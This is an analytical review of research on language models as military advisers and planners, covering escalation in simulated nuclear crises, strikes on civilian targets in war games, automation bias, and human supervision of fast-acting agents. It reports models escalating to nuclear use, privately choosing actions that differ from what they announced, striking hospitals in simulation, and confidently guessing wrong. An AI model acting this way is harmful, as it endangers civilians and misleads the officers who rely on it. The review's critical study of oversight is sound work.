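Early crisis games gave language models a reputation for aggression. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five off-the-shelf models act as national governments in simulated crises. According to the summary by Doumanas and colleagues, all five models escalated and entered arms races in ways that were hard to predict. They occasionally used nuclear weapons, and some escalated even from a neutral start. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 escalated less than the others.

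In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added the human comparison that those results lack. They recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the teams set rules for an American naval group facing Chinese militia boats, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the teams planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of players.

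Of the game's 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was the oldest and weakest model but the closest match by this measure, so resembling experts is different from being good at the task. The measure is also weak evidence of agreement, because an action counts as a match whenever the difference in how often it was chosen is not statistically significant.

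The models were less consistently aggressive than their reputation suggests. In the first move, all three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to let the new weapon do the targeting. Doumanas and colleagues describe the study as showing a preference for pre-emptive strikes, which is hard to reconcile with the models' greater inclination to hold fire.

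The simulated discussions differed more clearly from human ones. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the team's choices, but longer discussions led to more aggressive ones.

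If a model playing the enemy in a war game makes the same moves as a cautious commander and as a reckless one, the staff has tested its plan against only one kind of opponent. Newer models may do better. Doumanas and colleagues thought Claude 3.7 was exceptionally good at staging a debate between military specialists. But a model that writes a livelier debate could still have the pacifist and the sociopath make the same choices, and their study did not test for this.

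### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident replaced a side's choice with a more extreme one, and the other side saw only the result.

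By Payne's count, 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use. No model chose any of the eight concessions, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the accident rule raised to the maximum.

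| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with deadline | Share of appearances at or above the level of tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 mostly held back and lost when games had no deadline, but a deadline raised the median of its highest escalation level per game from 175 to 900, on a scale that ends at 1,000. Payne suggests that training GPT-5.2 to give harmless answers made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance.

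Other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline. The win rates also come from only 12 games. Even if those games were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The jump in escalation is better evidence than the win rates.

If the effect is real, it matters for ordinary planning, because a staff nearly always has a deadline. Before relying on a model's advice about the bridge, a planner could ask the question twice, once with "by 06:00" and once without, and see whether the model recommends more risk when given the deadline.

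The deadline also made the models' forecasts of each other less accurate. In one game, Claude was winning with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had earlier failed to carry out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that its opponent's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Gemini once wrote that an opponent's false alarms might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Human intelligence officers have made the same mistake, so it seems a second opinion from a model wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

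*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) noted the alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI that such experiments have produced. For the 95% figure, Payne counted every action at or above the tactical level, and his scale places a threat of strategic nuclear attack above the battlefield use of a weapon. Some of the games may therefore have involved a threat but no explosion.

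The rules also encouraged boldness. Every game had a winner, and in some scenarios one side read that its opportunity might not come again. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and both Claude and Gemini wrote about exploiting that reputation when they played him. Some of what Payne calls Gemini's "madman" personality therefore came from the instructions. His games are good evidence that models differ from one another and that framing changes their choices. But people might have behaved in much the same way under these rules, and Payne had no human players, so the games are not evidence that officers would have been more restrained.

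### Striking civilian targets

Drinkall assessed the models' choices against the law. He ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each, one model controlled six invented countries for 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Half of these actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

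The principle of distinction in international humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks on civilian targets. An attack on a dual-use target can be lawful, but the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Gemini struck at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Llama in 66.7%. All three struck dual-use targets an average of 15 to 17 times per simulation.

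Drinkall also used a few recent attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from a strike on each type of civilian or dual-use target. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average estimate for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

The menu makes the rates difficult to interpret. A simulation allows up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3), and choosing at random would produce 42 strikes on civilian targets on average. Llama averaged 3.5 and Gemini 0.9. The models therefore chose these targets far less often than chance, but they did not avoid them reliably, and even one deliberate strike on a hospital is a serious crime. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and that he had no human baseline. The models also had no legal adviser or commander who could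 reject a target.

The evidence for differences between models is stronger. Under the same instructions, Gemini struck civilian targets about a quarter as often as Llama. The region where Drinkall set the conflict made no clear difference. A headquarters that replaces one model with another should therefore repeat its legal tests, even if the two models draft equally good plans.

### What nobody mentioned

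Wilcox and Metcalf argue that models lack abduction, which they describe as inference about a problem that has no precedent. They treat this as a more basic lack than a lack of restraint. Generative AI, they argue, reasons by induction, predicting from earlier observations, but command needs abduction as well. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who looked for a meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War and found none. If no pattern exists, a system that depends on patterns has no basis for its predictions. They doubt that letting models practise against themselves would help much, because the simulations would inherit the gaps in the data.

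Their example is the War College's cyber-attack exercise of 1 July 2025, in which neither the students nor the AI system, Donovan, raised Taiwan. The students' final policy was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied Donovan. The omission emerged when the lead facilitator remarked that student papers had been leaving out Taiwan since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

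This is poor evidence for a difference between people and models, because the students missed Taiwan too. The facilitator noticed the omission, but he used induction, comparing these papers with those of earlier classes. The model's training data must also have covered Taiwan. In the oral examination, every model that could choose a region chose the Indo-Pacific, and Boyce and colleagues think this probably reflects how much people have published about it.

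The 1 July exercise probably also used an old model, GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf say that Donovan was running it in another game later that month. They describe their own evidence as anecdotal.

Since then, language models have proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. No earlier text contained those proofs, so the strong claim that models can't go beyond their data is wrong. But people had already stated these problems precisely, and a proof can be checked. The proofs therefore don't resolve the narrower worry that a model may accept the boundaries of a question. The students accepted those boundaries too, so the claim that people are better at questioning them still needs evidence.

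Researchers could test this by taking 40 planning problems and removing one important consideration from each, such as an ally's likely reaction or a second river crossing. Officers, models and mixed teams would first write a plan and then list what the problem had left out. If the models found the gaps only when asked, a standing instruction to look for them would correct much of this weakness. If officers found gaps that the models missed even when asked, Wilcox and Metcalf would have a much stronger case.

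### Which limits may last

Several of the weaknesses these studies found look temporary. Engineers can give an assistant the positions of its units and a detailed model of the terrain. At the War College, Gemini's answers and the sound of its voice both got worse after 10 or 15 minutes, so the voice software may have caused part of the problem. A newer model may be better at defending a correct answer, though that needs testing.

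Local knowledge is harder to classify. Officers read terrain well partly because they have moved soldiers across similar ground, and better maps and sensors will probably reduce that advantage. Other facts are known to only one person until a colleague asks. A driver may know that the forest track floods after an hour of rain and have had no reason to report it. An agent could message the driver, but it would have to suspect there was something to ask about, and the driver would have to take the message seriously.

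An officer who has worked with a commander for a year knows a lot about her intent that she has never written down. A model usually gets only a paragraph, which can leave out the hardest part, how to act when her priorities conflict. In the crisis game by Lamparth and colleagues, the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the naval group and avoid escalation. Adding these priorities to the instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. The model may have put protecting service members ahead of avoiding escalation, as the order implied. An adviser would have to ask the president whether he wanted that.

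A model with access to a commander's past decisions might predict her preferences quite well, so this advantage could shrink too. But she can still change her mind, and she may want to discuss the reasons first. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin describe an officer at an Army workshop who worried about recommending an AI-generated plan to his commander without being able to explain why. A model can supply an explanation, but it may have little to do with how the model reached the recommendation. An officer who has worked through the plan can better answer the commander's next question.

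Besides their skills, officers bring a stake in the outcome. Wilcox and Metcalf write that good staff officers "own" a problem, partly because soldiers' lives depend on their work. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may reason about nuclear war without it. He also acknowledges that the human taboo against nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks, since people have faced few comparable crises.

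Having a stake in the outcome doesn't always improve judgement. Doumanas and colleagues cite research on the war in Ukraine in which people's loyalties distorted how they assigned responsibility for civilian casualties. A model that doesn't share a staff's fear or anger could be a useful check on their judgement. Officers' stake in the outcome is a good reason to keep them involved, but it doesn't necessarily make their forecasts more accurate.

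Models will not gain the authority to choose goals simply by improving. Payne's rules defined winning in advance, but in a real crisis somebody has to decide whether a piece of territory is worth risking nuclear war, or whether the brigade should hold its bridge or bring the cut-off company home. A model may set out the consequences better than the staff can, and may even argue better for one of the choices. A government could still give it more authority, but that would be a political decision about who should make such choices.

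Doumanas and colleagues suggest that a model could temporarily replace a commander who is dead or out of contact. Their experiment gives little support for this, because it measured how well models described battles from a hobby game. In armies, the next officer in the chain of command already takes over in this situation. A model could help that officer catch up on the plan, a task much closer to what the experiment tested.

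## Why people accept wrong advice or reject good advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People fail at this in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence for it. In the formula for team accuracy, automation bias lowers the probability that an officer keeps his own answer when only he is right, and algorithm aversion lowers the probability that he follows the model when only the model is right.

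*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software, describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A logistics officer who loads water for 120 soldiers because the model wrote "120" makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she skips the radio log because the model usually flags changes in numbers and has flagged none.

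Both automation bias and algorithm aversion have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles failed, and the established practice was to rely on the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the opposite mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

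Anchoring, the pull of the first proposal seen, can affect an officer before he has formed his own opinion. In the earlier example of 100 bridges, the officer judges 70 correctly and the model 80, and their errors are independent. Suppose the officer sees the model's answers first and adopts them on half the bridges where he would otherwise have disagreed. His score rises from 70 to 75, so the model seems to have helped. But he now gets wrong seven of the 14 bridges that only he would have got right, so the best score the team could reach by always picking the right member falls from 94 to 87.

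### "The machine said it was okay"

On 18 July 2025, the U.S. Army War College ran a war game set in the Pacific for officers on a course for theatre-level army staffs. One team could use the AI system Donovan, which ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier games. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed, which was still early in the game.

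Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team adopted it as a starting point. The players realised only after 30 minutes of play that they lacked the resources to carry it out. One of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team was slow to adjust and nearly lost the game.

The team did not notice the problem for half an hour, which looks like anchoring. The player's remark looks like automation bias, because the team had already seen the evidence against the plan. Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence anecdotal, since it consists of one team and one remark. A team could anchor just as firmly on a bad plan from a confident colonel. A current model with access to the resource data would also be less likely to make the mistake in the plan.

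The game suggests that delaying access to a model is not enough. Wilcox and Metcalf don't say that the players had to write their own plan, or even list their resources, before asking Donovan. A list would have given the players something to check Donovan's plan against.

A far more serious case became public in September 2026, when Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes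 that the story relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war".

In the War College game, everyone knew which plan had come from the machine. But readers of an intelligence report may not know that a central claim came from a chatbot and needs checking, because the report carries an analyst's authority. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) takes the incident as a sign that a human in the loop offers less protection than people hope, and contrasts it with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly disbelieved a computer's warning of an American missile launch. Still, people caught the error about the ship before anyone boarded it, so human checking did work, though late.

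### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

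People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks, because it shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. The fall at the upper end is also based on few people. About three-quarters of participants scored in the bottom third of the scale for AI background, and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

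In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets changed their answer about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for factors such as age and AI background. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

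Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. These figures probably greatly overstate aversion. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included it. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice.

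The AI was right in about 258 of the 516 rounds. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, they needed correcting in about 59 of those rounds. They changed their answer in about 29, so by this rough estimate they accepted half the corrections they needed. The figures for wrong advice are more reliable, because someone who changes a right answer after wrong advice has followed that advice.

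Even so, Kahn and colleagues are generous in calling the cadets "better calibrated". The advice was right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a choice between two answers, and the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A cadet who ignored every recommendation would have shown no automation bias. The experiment is good evidence that future officers don't automatically defer to a machine on a task they can check by eye, but much weaker evidence about how they would treat a machine's advice on a 40-page plan.

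### Fluent reasons, guesses and persuasion

The aircraft aid gave only a verdict, but a language model usually gives reasons too, which can be fluent even when its answer is wrong. A convincing case is evidence for a plan only if the model produces such cases less often for bad plans than for good ones. If 95% of a model's good plans and 90% of its bad ones come with a convincing case, an officer who thought a plan was 80% likely to be good should raise that estimate only to about 81% after reading the case.

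Some models also guess often when they can't answer a question correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. If such a model answers 80 questions in 100 correctly, it gives wrong answers to about 12 of the rest and declines eight. About one in eight of the answers an officer receives is then wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of such questions, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). At that rate, a model that also answered 80 questions correctly would be wrong in about one answer in 100. A headquarters that compares models only by how many questions they answer correctly would miss this difference.

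Models are also very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The effect may differ for a commander, who is comparing plans rather than deciding whether to give to charity, and who has a staff to argue with. But persuasive skill helps a team only when the model is right, because a persuasive model that is wrong makes it harder for an officer to keep her own correct answer.

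In the War College's oral examination, models often backed down when an examiner challenged them. An officer may therefore become more confident in his position whether he accepts a model's first answer or objects to it, even though he has learned nothing new about the enemy.

### Why an explanation can make things worse

In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024) argues that having an AI explain itself, an obvious way to help people judge its advice, makes them more likely to defer to it without making the team more accurate. People generally assume that others are telling the truth unless they notice signs of deception, and an AI shows none of the usual signs. An explanation also describes how the AI reached its answer, not how to find the right one. Ryseff concludes that explanations are unnecessary for people who can work out the answer and will mainly impress the rest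 with the AI's effort.

Explanations can help people who can't easily find an answer but could check it. If an explanation includes "*S* = 120, from the brigade order", the logistics officer can compare that number with the radio log in a minute. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also mentions an experiment in which people were better able to verify and steer a data analysis when it was divided into goals and assumptions they could edit.

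*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 308 people relied on a model when answering hard factual questions with two possible answers. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from the model, with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | People's accuracy if the model is right half the time | People's accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time |
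|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that people would agree just as often with a better model. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, so they increased over-reliance. But if the model is usually right, people who see explanations would still answer more questions correctly, because they accept more good advice. In the experiment, where the model was wrong half the time, people did best with sources alone. A mostly accurate model should provide both sources and explanations. If the model were right 90% of the time, people would do best by accepting every answer.

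Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot test, which is why participants agreed so often with wrong answers. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research showing that people accept demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60–80% of the time. That is close to Kim's figures but far above the cadets' 8%. The cadets could check the advice against the aircraft's shape. Acceptance varies too much between tasks for a single rate to describe how prone people are to automation bias.

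The sources in Kim's experiment were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful. A staff could depend less on individual diligence by making one officer responsible for opening the source of every number in an order.

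### Committing to a view first

If officers write down their own answer before seeing the model's, the model's answer can't anchor theirs. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. However, three of them failed in a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence risk, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. People may also resist these steps. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often find the steps that reduce over-reliance most frustrating or cumbersome.

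A larger problem is that people may become attached to answers they have written down. The radiologists in the knee-scan study committed to a diagnosis first and rarely gave it up when only the AI was right. Committing first may help officers keep their own good answers but also lead them to reject more of the model's good answers.

This trade-off gets worse as models improve. Suppose the officer is still correct on 70 of the 100 bridges, but the model is now correct on 95. On average, only the officer is correct on 3.5 bridges, and only the model is correct on 28.5. If committing first makes him 40 percentage points more likely to keep his answer when only he is correct, the team gains 1.4 correct answers. If it also makes him five points less likely to follow the model when only the model is correct, the team loses 1.4 correct answers, which cancels the gain.

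A staff could reduce this problem by committing to facts and limits, rather than a plan, before asking the model. If the players in the Pacific game had first listed their ships, fuel and ammunition, they would have had little reason to defend a plan of their own and could have quickly seen that Donovan's was impossible. *Who Does What?* (2026) suggests that the model could also help structure the decision, for instance by asking guiding questions. This may encourage people to think more actively, whereas a model that explains an answer may increase automation bias.

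### Uncertainty, silence and dissent

A model can also give a confidence estimate with its answer, but this helps only if the estimate is lower when the answer is wrong. An officer who sees "90% confident" beside every plan can't tell which one to check. Kim and colleagues report that earlier studies of uncertainty in language models had mixed results, and that only some ways of expressing uncertainty improved how people relied on the models.

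Contradictions can help people reject wrong advice. In Kim's experiment, people agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. A headquarters could ask a model the same question five times in fresh sessions and show the officer where the answers differ. But none of the right answers in the experiment contained contradictions, so it couldn't measure how often such a warning would also lead people to reject good advice.

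A model could also withhold advice when it has little to add. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested selective advice in a series of personal-finance decisions. One group received advice on every decision. The other group knew that the AI would advise selectively, and the AI withheld advice on some decisions at random. All the advice was sound, and participants never learned whether they had been right.

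When the AI gave advice only some of the time, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received, while people with less confidence in their expertise tended to accept less. With constant advice, the self-rated experts accepted less of it over time, even though it was still good. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with their own judgement. Exploratory results suggest that selective advice also made the self-rated experts more accurate.

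An experienced operations officer might therefore pay more attention to a model that gives advice less often. But missing advice could also cause errors of omission. If a model's output doesn't mention a ford across the river, the officer needs to know whether the model found no threat there or lacked the information to assess it. The display should distinguish between the two.

Having a second model argue against the first is harder to assess, because there is little direct evidence on how it affects officers' decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people over-relied on an AI less when they were asked to consider for themselves why its suggestion might be wrong. An officer who reads a second model's objections may do less of that thinking. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also worry about "algorithmic monoculture", in which similar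 systems all miss the same thing.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are bad, and the second model objects to 80% of the bad plans and 20% of the good ones. It raises eight useful objections and 18 useless ones, so an officer who ignores them all will be right about 69% of the time. If it instead objects to only 2% of the good plans, about four in five of its objections are useful. The second model should therefore have to support each objection with a fact that someone can check.

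### Learning when to trust a model

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to "break" models in training before using them in operations, so that they see the limitations for themselves. Ryseff wants soldiers to practise repeatedly with prototypes under realistic conditions, and thinks they would learn a system's strengths and weaknesses as they would a colleague's. The cadet experiment is consistent with both ideas, since cadets receive instruction in AI. But cadets also differ from the public in other ways, so Kahn and colleagues can't show that the instruction caused the result.

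Seeing a model fail during training could also make people trust it too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system more after seeing it fail, even when it was normally very reliable. If an instructor shows trainees 20 examples and the model fails in ten of them, but it actually fails once in 100, the trainees may go on to reject a lot of good advice.

Trainees may stop checking if the training includes only realistic failure rates. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Checking a more accurate model less is partly reasonable. People who catch half the errors of a model that is wrong 20% of the time still accept ten bad answers in 100, while people who catch none of the errors of a model that is wrong 2% of the time accept only two. However, those two may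 be the errors that matter most.

Trainees could first see many of the model's failures, to learn what they look like, and then practise at its normal failure rate with feedback on every decision. Instructors should count both the bad advice trainees accept and the good advice they reject. They would have to repeat some of the training for each new model, because an officer who remembers GPT-4o's weaknesses may look for errors that a current model no longer makes.

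Trust should follow measured accuracy, but some designs make a machine's authority depend on trust itself. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a planner and an AI weighing the military advantage of a cyber-attack against harm to civilians. In their model, the AI's authority changes at this rate:

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

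With starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the rate was 0.18, so the AI gained authority even though its competence started at 0.40, below the planner's expertise of 0.50. Trust and authority rose for the first half hour, then trust collapsed faster than the controls could reduce the AI's authority. No people took part, and Maathuis and Cools chose the values, so the result shows a risk in one design rather than how planners behave. A headquarters could avoid the problem by expanding an AI's authority only after it has passed tests on the task in question.

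### Intuition and lost practice

A staff could rely on a model appropriately today and still lose the ability to do so later. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat base their argument on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used the term *coup d'œil*, or "inward eye", for a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. They argue that commanders develop this ability through education, experience and repeated independent judgement. If a model supplies the first interpretation every time, commanders get less of that practice. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly fear that routine use will weaken judgement that officers take a career to build.

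The argument is plausible, but neither article measures loss of skill in officers. The nearest evidence is civilian research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. This is a bigger worry for a lieutenant who has never planned an attack alone than for a colonel who has planned dozens.

A counterargument is that models free officers from routine work and leave more time for judgement. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Army Research Laboratory, expect AI-enabled systems to let commanders and staffs make more and better decisions. An officer who no longer spends three hours on fuel tables could use that time to study the enemy's options. She could also war-game five plans instead of one, and so might get more practice than her predecessors.

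Whether she does depends on how the headquarters uses the time. If it asks for three times as many plans, she may spend those hours approving them, and Madison and colleagues themselves warn about people merely supervising AI outputs they don't adequately understand. More decisions will improve her intuition only if she makes them herself and learns how they turned out. Working out fuel tables by hand may also have had some value, because an officer who has done many of them is more likely to notice an impossible figure. Officers probably need to do only enough of this work to recognise a bad answer.

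No study has yet followed officers for long enough to show how regular use of an assistant affects their planning. An army could give one group of captains an assistant for most of their planning for a year, let a second group use it only after making their own plans, and then test both groups with and without it. If the first group did better with the assistant but worse without it, the army would still have to judge how often a headquarters is likely to lose its connection in a war.

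Wilcox and Metcalf advise users to stop and work without the machine whenever it begins to erode their understanding of the plan, but people who feel they understand a plan won't know when to stop. The Army already has a better check, the back brief, in which subordinates explain to their commander in detail how they intend to carry out the mission. If a captain gives this brief without the model's notes, and the commander asks what happens if the forest track floods, both will soon find out how well the captain understands the plan.

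## How much people can check at machine speed

AI tools can produce options far faster than a staff can read them. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, two vendors' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer needs 30 seconds to check one solution. Checking 6,000 would take 50 hours, so 50 officers would have to work without a break to keep up with one tool. One officer could check 120 solutions in an hour, or 2% of them.

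In practice, the officer reads the top of a ranked list. If she reads ten of the roughly 300 solutions for each problem, the ranking has already excluded the other 290 or so. If the ranking were no better than chance, the best solution would have about a one in 30 chance of being among her ten.

Whoever sets the ranking therefore shapes the decision. Suppose a programmer gave speed twice the weight of surprise. All ten solutions might then take the brigade down the main road. A commander who prefers the forest track would still formally be in the loop, but she would have to pick from ten versions of a plan she doesn't want.

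She can partly correct this by setting the weights herself and having someone read a random sample of the low-ranked solutions. If 20 of the 290 are better than anything in the top ten, a random sample of ten has about an even chance of including one of them. Reading the sample takes five minutes at 30 seconds per solution.

### Errors that get past the reviewers

Suppose a staff has a list of 1,000 targets and 3% of them are wrong, for instance because a building has changed hands. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors find 24 of the 30 and miss six.

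errors remaining = number of targets × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With 13,000 targets, the same rates leave 78 errors. To get back down to six, the reviewers would have to catch 98.5% of them.

The catch rate will probably fall as the list grows, unless the staff grows too. If a thorough review takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 staff hours. To finish within a day, a headquarters needs 21 reviewers on duty around the clock, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. With only seven on duty, each target gets ten minutes. If the catch rate then drops to 50%, 15 wrong targets remain.

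If a second reviewer independently catches 80% of the six remaining errors, about one is left. But if both reviewers rely on the same old satellite image, the second may also miss all six, and getting a new image would help more than getting another reviewer's approval.

### What a supervisor needs

Supervising an agent that keeps working is harder than reviewing a list. According to an August 2026 paper by Richard and colleagues on testing agentic command systems, a supervisor needs to know what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where it stops being reliable. She also needs enough time to act, the authority to stop the system and a workload that one person can manage.

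These requirements affect one another. Suppose an agent orders the loading of a helicopter that will leave in 20 minutes. The supervisor notices after 12 minutes that the load is too small, so her intervention window, the time between noticing a problem and its consequences, is eight minutes. She needs five minutes to work out what the agent has done and two to stop the flight, which leaves one minute to spare. If she first has to deal with another problem that takes seven minutes, the helicopter will leave before she can stop it. Richard and colleagues cite research on supervising remote vehicles and other systems in which the time available was consistently among the best predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than experience.

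The load can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. If an agent makes 12 recommendations an hour and each takes four minutes to check, the officer spends 48 minutes of every hour checking. A second agent with the same output raises that to 96 minutes. Either the backlog grows by nine recommendations an hour or she cuts each check to two and a half minutes. Such systems tend to produce more when a lot is happening, so the officer has the least time per decision in the middle of a battle.

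In a 2014 review of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and less able to recover when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. That is a reason to worry more about software that ranks targets than about software that summarises reports. The review predates modern language models, which can at least answer a supervisor's questions.

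More automation can still be the better choice on average. Suppose it raises a staff's score from 85 to 95 when the software works, but lowers it from 70 to 40 when the software fails. The staff's average score rises as long as the software fails less than a quarter of the time. However, averaging gives every failure the same weight, even though an enemy will try to cause failures at the worst moment.

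### When approval becomes a rubber stamp

Richard and colleagues imagine a system that continuously proposes new tasks for units across a theatre. Officers approve more and more of its proposals. This could be because the system has improved or because approving has become a habit, and the approval rate alone can't show which.

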